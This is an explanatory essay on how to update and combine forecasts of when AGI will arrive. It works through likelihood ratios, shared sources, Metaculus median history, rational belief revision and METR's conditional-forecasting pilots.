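| Outside audit finds a large acceleration | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Outside audit finds no such acceleration | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 10% |

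An audit is stronger evidence than an opinion in this example because auditors are much less likely to report an acceleration that isn't there. But Ana would learn as much from an insider's late forecast as from an audit that found nothing, because insiders rarely give late forecasts. She has a 69% chance of hearing an early forecast, which would raise her estimate by 9 points, and a 31% chance of hearing a late one, which would lower it by 20. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so she has no reason to change her estimate before the insider speaks.

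Ana's 30% must also leave out the signal she is about to add. If she took the 30% from a forecasting site whose users had already heard the insider's forecast, she would be counting that forecast twice.

### Five insiders with one source

Now suppose that five employees of one company tell Ana they expect AGI by 2030. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each of them, her estimate rises to about 76%. But if all five based their opinion on the same internal chart, she has only one piece of evidence, and her estimate should stay close to 39%. If they drew on two separate sources, it should be about 49%.

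Ana can avoid the mistake by asking, for each new insider, how likely that person was to agree given what she has already heard. Someone who saw the same chart will probably agree whether or not AGI is near. If the chance of agreement is 98% when AGI is near and 95% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.03. The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about experts: if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. An employee who had seen the chart and still expected AGI much later would tell Ana more than a sixth employee who agreed.

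Shared sources are common in public forecasts too. METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace drew on Anthropic's records, and the AI Futures Project's forecast that month relied heavily on METR's estimate. The Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question with 1,900 forecasters, lists the AI Futures Project's post among the factors that matter to the answer. If Ana gave the three likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 2 and multiplied them, she would go from 30% to 87%, compared with 63% for METR's estimate alone. The two later forecasts add something, since the forecasters could have found a flaw in METR's work, but much less than two independent studies would.

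### Rescaling a forecast

Forecasters' track record can also be used to shorten or lengthen the predicted wait. If past milestones took 60% of the time forecasters predicted, a median 14 years away would become 14 × 0.6, or 8.4, years away. In December 2026, that would move the median from late 2040 to spring 2035. The same factor applies to the rest of the distribution, so a 90% date 40 years away would become 24 years away.

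One could also correct for such a record by subtracting years instead of multiplying. If forecasters expected a group of milestones to take ten years and they took six, the wait was 40% shorter than predicted, or four years shorter. Subtracting four years from a 14-year median leaves 10 years, while cutting it by 40% leaves 8.4. For a date 40 years away, the two methods give 36 and 24 years. Few long-range forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so there is little evidence about which method would work better for AGI.

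The bigger problem is that different records give very different factors.

| Record | Actual wait as a share of the predicted wait | A median 14 years away becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey, narrow tasks | About 100% | 14 years |
| Cotra's tasks for 2026 | 67% to 77% | 9 to 11 years |
| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | 133% | 19 years |
| Company leaders, by Todd's rule of thumb | 100% to 300% | 14 to 42 years |
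| AI Impacts' 2024 forecast for a famous open problem | 6% | 10 months |

A correction factor is useful only for similar forecasters on similar questions. The mathematics forecast doesn't show that AGI is ten months away. Todd's rule describes company leaders, who tend to predict early, so it isn't a reason to triple the wait in a cautious survey. A factor calculated only from milestones that have already arrived will also be too low, because it leaves out the late ones that haven't arrived yet.

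The same forecasters can need different corrections for different subjects, as Cotra did for mathematics and event planning, and as Epoch AI found for the 2025 benchmarks. Forecasters can also overestimate AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial in molecular biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to succeed. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Raising the 27% because forecasters had underestimated AI on benchmarks would have made the forecast worse.

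### Do early milestones make AGI more likely?

In January 2026, Cotra forecast both smaller AI milestones and much larger events, including what she now calls parity, the point when the leading AI company would lose less by firing all its human technical staff than by giving up its AI agents. By August she judged that the smaller milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she did not think she should "mechanically" raise her probabilities for the larger events.

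Cotra's main reason was that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favors AI. Early success on such tasks is fairly likely even if AGI is far away. If Ana thinks this success had a 60% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 50% chance if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and her estimate of AGI by 2030 rises from 30% to 34%. Cotra added that people she respected had told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. If her long-range forecasts were too bullish as well, the faster milestones may only have canceled out that error.

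Lifland and colleagues argue for a larger revision because recent progress has been so much faster than the historical pace that forecasters should expect AGI much sooner, even if AI research speeds up no further. If AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent rate, it would reach their milestone of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. This argument partly avoids Cotra's objection, because research judgment is closer to what AGI requires than winning a video game is. But it assumes that the recent pace will last, and it relies heavily on evidence about one company.

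A run of surprises should also count for more than a single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, but that this alone was not much of a reason to change a forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Later models led to a bigger revision. If each surprise were twice as likely in a world with AGI by 2030 as in one without it, three independent surprises would raise the odds of AGI by 2030 eightfold. The true figure would be lower because successive models share methods and developers, so the surprises are not independent.

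Cotra's caution seems right for lists of tasks like hers. Direct evidence that the whole process of AI research has sped up should move an estimate more, if that evidence holds up.

### What has happened to the Metaculus forecast

Forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer since 2021. Matthew Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question has a long public record that can help test whether to expect this trend to continue and adopt an earlier date now. The question counts AGI as having arrived when a single system passes a demanding Turing test and shows skill with robots, among other requirements. 80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict, because robots lag behind, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

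| When | Median date | Years away (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | 25 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 17 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 8 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.5 |

The median moved 17 years earlier in about five years, though it drifted later during 2021. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) attributes the drop of about a decade in spring 2022 to several AI breakthroughs that came sooner than many had expected. The 2023 figure comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which also gives a date of mid-2057 for a year earlier. That date is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the other figures from 2022. In early 2026 the median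 moved seven months earlier in under three weeks, judging by copies of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February and 15 March.

The 2023 post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. If this continued, the predicted date would meet the actual date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 moved 16 years earlier each year and pointed to 31 October 2023. AGI did not arrive by either date, and on 13 October 2025 the Metaculus median was still eight years away.

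Extrapolating a trend toward later dates would have failed too. By February 2026 the median had shifted later by two years in a single year, according to 80,000 Hours. By December it had shifted earlier by three years. The direction of past revisions has been a poor guide to the next one.

Metaculus forecasts can also change because different people take part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids this problem by tracking individuals who made at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because people defined AGI differently and the author rounded their dates, but it suggests that the reversals on Metaculus were not just due to changes in who took part.

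A revised forecast may also reflect a change of method rather than new evidence about AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the *AI 2027* team's median forecast for fully automated coding had shifted by roughly three to five years since April 2025. Improvements to the model accounted for more of the shift than new evidence did, so most of it was not a sign that AI progress had changed pace.

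### When a run of revisions is reasonable

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, in an essay about changing one's mind on AI risk, that a rational forecaster can predict which way a forecast will probably move, although people often say otherwise. The forecaster can't expect it to move up or down on average, because any such change should already be part of the forecast. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, can be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 99% chance of gaining one point is balanced by the 1% chance of losing 99.

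*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a longer-running example. A politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe makes victory a little more likely, so an observer's estimate can rise every day for months without the observer making any error.

AGI forecasts can behave in the same way. Suppose Ana thinks AGI will arrive in four years if and only if progress is fast in every one of them. She gives each year a 75% chance of fast progress, so her estimate that AGI will arrive by then starts at 32%. If each year's progress is fast, her estimate rises to 42%, then 56%, then 75%, then 100%. Four upward revisions in a row would make her look too slow to learn, but she had given that sequence a 32% chance from the beginning. If progress had been slow in any year, her estimate would have dropped to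 zero.

An unbiased forecaster can also keep moving the expected date later. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance each year expects it in about 33 years on average, and still does after a year without AGI. Each year without AGI therefore moves the expected date one year later. If AGI arrives, the date moves about 32 years earlier, which offsets the small delays on average.

Carlsmith's rule does limit how likely people should think a large increase in their estimate is. They should give at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will rise x-fold. At 30%, Ana should give at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 60%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 90%. If she is 90% sure that next year's models will impress her enough to raise her estimate to 50%, her estimate today should be at least 45% (0.9 × 50%), so it would be a mistake to stay at 30% until she sees them.

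Carlsmith caught himself making a similar mistake. In a report, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant advanced systems existing by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if he met such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realized he expected to be much more frightened than that.

Adjusting an estimate early makes sense only if the future opinion will be better informed. Someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely after takeoff, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Likewise, a forecaster who expects the excitement around a product launch to be misleading shouldn't adjust for it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then.

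Augenblick and Rabin also offer a test of whether someone's revisions are too large. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a probability of 30%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes. On average, a rational forecaster's total movement should equal the starting uncertainty by the time a yes-or-no question has an answer. A swing from 30% to 60% adds 0.09 of movement, so Ana can expect to make only two or three swings that large. But one forecaster's record seldom proves anything, because by their cautious bound it would take 28 such swings to reject rational forecasting with 95% confidence.

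The test is more powerful with many forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. If AI forecasters share this habit, readers should discount a sudden change in a Metaculus median a little.

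The test can't show whether the Metaculus series was rational. It works for probabilities because they must stay between 0 and 100%. Expected values have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of them, however wild, is likely under some set of circumstances. A median date for AGI has much the same problem, since AGI might arrive next year, in a century or never. A better test would track the probability forecasters gave to AGI arriving by a fixed year, such as 2030.

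### When to defer to other people

Most people lack both the time and the knowledge to do these calculations well, and might prefer to adopt someone else's forecast. Philosophers who study disagreement often start with peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and judge it equally well. In an example by David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that it also matters who reasoned correctly, and that someone who judged the evidence well should not have to split the difference with someone who judged it badly.

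The restaurant case works because the friends have a track record on bills, whereas nobody has one on AGI. Sarma and colleagues call this lack of a record the most important weakness of expert surveys, because it means nobody can tell whether the experts' probabilities are well calibrated. Insiders and outsiders also have different evidence, so they are not peers in the philosophers' sense. Neither group has shown that it judges the evidence better.

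Goldman suggests that non-experts can judge indirectly which experts are reliable, by considering how well they argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, the interests that might bias them and their track record. For AGI, these signs conflict. Company leaders have predicted well recently but have a large financial stake in the answer. Academic researchers have less of a financial stake, but they gave inconsistent answers and were slow to notice what AI could do.

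Experts also disagree with each other, so a reader who wants to defer to them first has to decide which ones. In 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. AI solved one the following year.

Deference works better on questions with close deadlines. Someone who wants to know next year's benchmark scores usually can't do better than the median forecast of a group that follows AI closely, because such groups have track records on similar questions. For AGI, other people's forecasts are evidence to weigh, but no group has earned enough trust to replace the reader's own judgment entirely.

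80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion. It gives some weight to all five groups it reviewed and infers that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, but it prefers to estimate the date from the underlying trends. It argues that if 30% of experts say your airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, you shouldn't carry on as though there were no risk. This analogy is a good argument for preparing for early AGI, but it doesn't help to decide whether the probability is 10% or 50%, because either would be far too high a risk for a flight.

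### Combining groups that differ in knowledge and bias

Combining two groups' forecasts makes sense only if they are about the same event. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that forecasters of human-level AI might have been predicting "radically different things", and that it was unclear how to use their answers together. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 from LEAP's experts, for an AGI that has to be on sale but needs no physical skills. The Metaculus median is 2030, for a version that requires robots. Averaging the two gives 2040, which is not a forecast of either milestone.

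When groups mean the same thing by AGI, the right weights depend on why they disagree. In the earlier invented case, the 250 most optimistic of 1,000 equally informed researchers joined AI companies. The insiders' median was 2035 and the outsiders' was 2055. A simple average gives 2045, which is too early. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.25 × 2035 + 0.75 × 2055, or 2050, the correct median for all 1,000. If the insiders expected AGI sooner because they had seen better evidence, they would deserve far more than a quarter of the weight.

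Both explanations are partly true, so a reader has to try several sets of weights. Suppose, again for illustration, that insiders give a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 under one definition, independent AI forecasters give 40%, and a broad panel of experts gives 10%. Equal weights give 37%. Counting the insiders half as much as each of the other groups gives 32%, and counting them twice as much gives 43%. The choice of weights matters, but these estimates differ by much less than those from relying on a single group, which range from 10% to 60%.

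The weights should also vary with the question. AI specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on language and mathematics benchmarks, but superforecasters were more accurate than virologists in the molecular biology trial. Superforecasters predicted success rates of 8% without language models and 16% with them, while Parry and colleagues found that virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30% and 40%. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups is uncertain, but it is still a reason to rely less on specialists when predicting how much ordinary people will achieve with a new tool.

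Changes of opinion can also be informative. In mid-2025, LEAP's superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" to describe AI's likely importance. Nine months later, their most common choice was "technology of the century", with 43% of answers. When one group keeps moving toward an opinion another group already held, a reader has some reason to lean toward the second group before the first group gets there. But the Metaculus record is a reason not to assume that such a trend will continue.

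### Asking before the result is known

Once a result is public, skeptics and enthusiasts can easily adjust its likelihood ratio to fit what they already believe. One remedy is to ask forecasters in advance how much each possible result would change their minds.

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, and how their answers would change if AI passed various hypothetical tests. Progress would meet that threshold if "effective compute" grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

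| Hypothetical finding | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that learning how AI did on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, but almost all the movement comes from the superforecasters. Their medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' imply a ratio of about 1.03. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects, so learning that it had would barely change their forecasts. Or they may have doubted that success would speed up progress much.

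The superforecasters can't have been so sure. A person who says 8% now and 18% after a finding can give that finding at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is about 8%. This is only a guide to what the group thought, since the 8% and 18% are medians and may come from different people.

The experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from AI succeeding on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. They disagreed more about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical despite the panel's agreement.

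The groups disagreed most about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, but the gap remained. For example, tripling a 0.3% chance gives only 0.9%. In their explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

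With 18 participants, these numbers are only suggestive. Answers to several questions differed by factors of about a thousand, which makes the medians fragile, and some participants seem to have misunderstood the definitions. All the experts had experience forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so they were not typical AI researchers. METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This is relevant to the forecasts, but the speedup is below the pilot's threshold and concerns a single company.

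The molecular biology study also included a second survey of forecasters after the trial. Before the trial, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. In the trial, language models helped novices much less than most forecasters had expected. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell to 0.2%. The organizers had also asked beforehand how different results would affect each forecast, which helps to distinguish forecasters who never thought the trial mattered much from those who ignored it.
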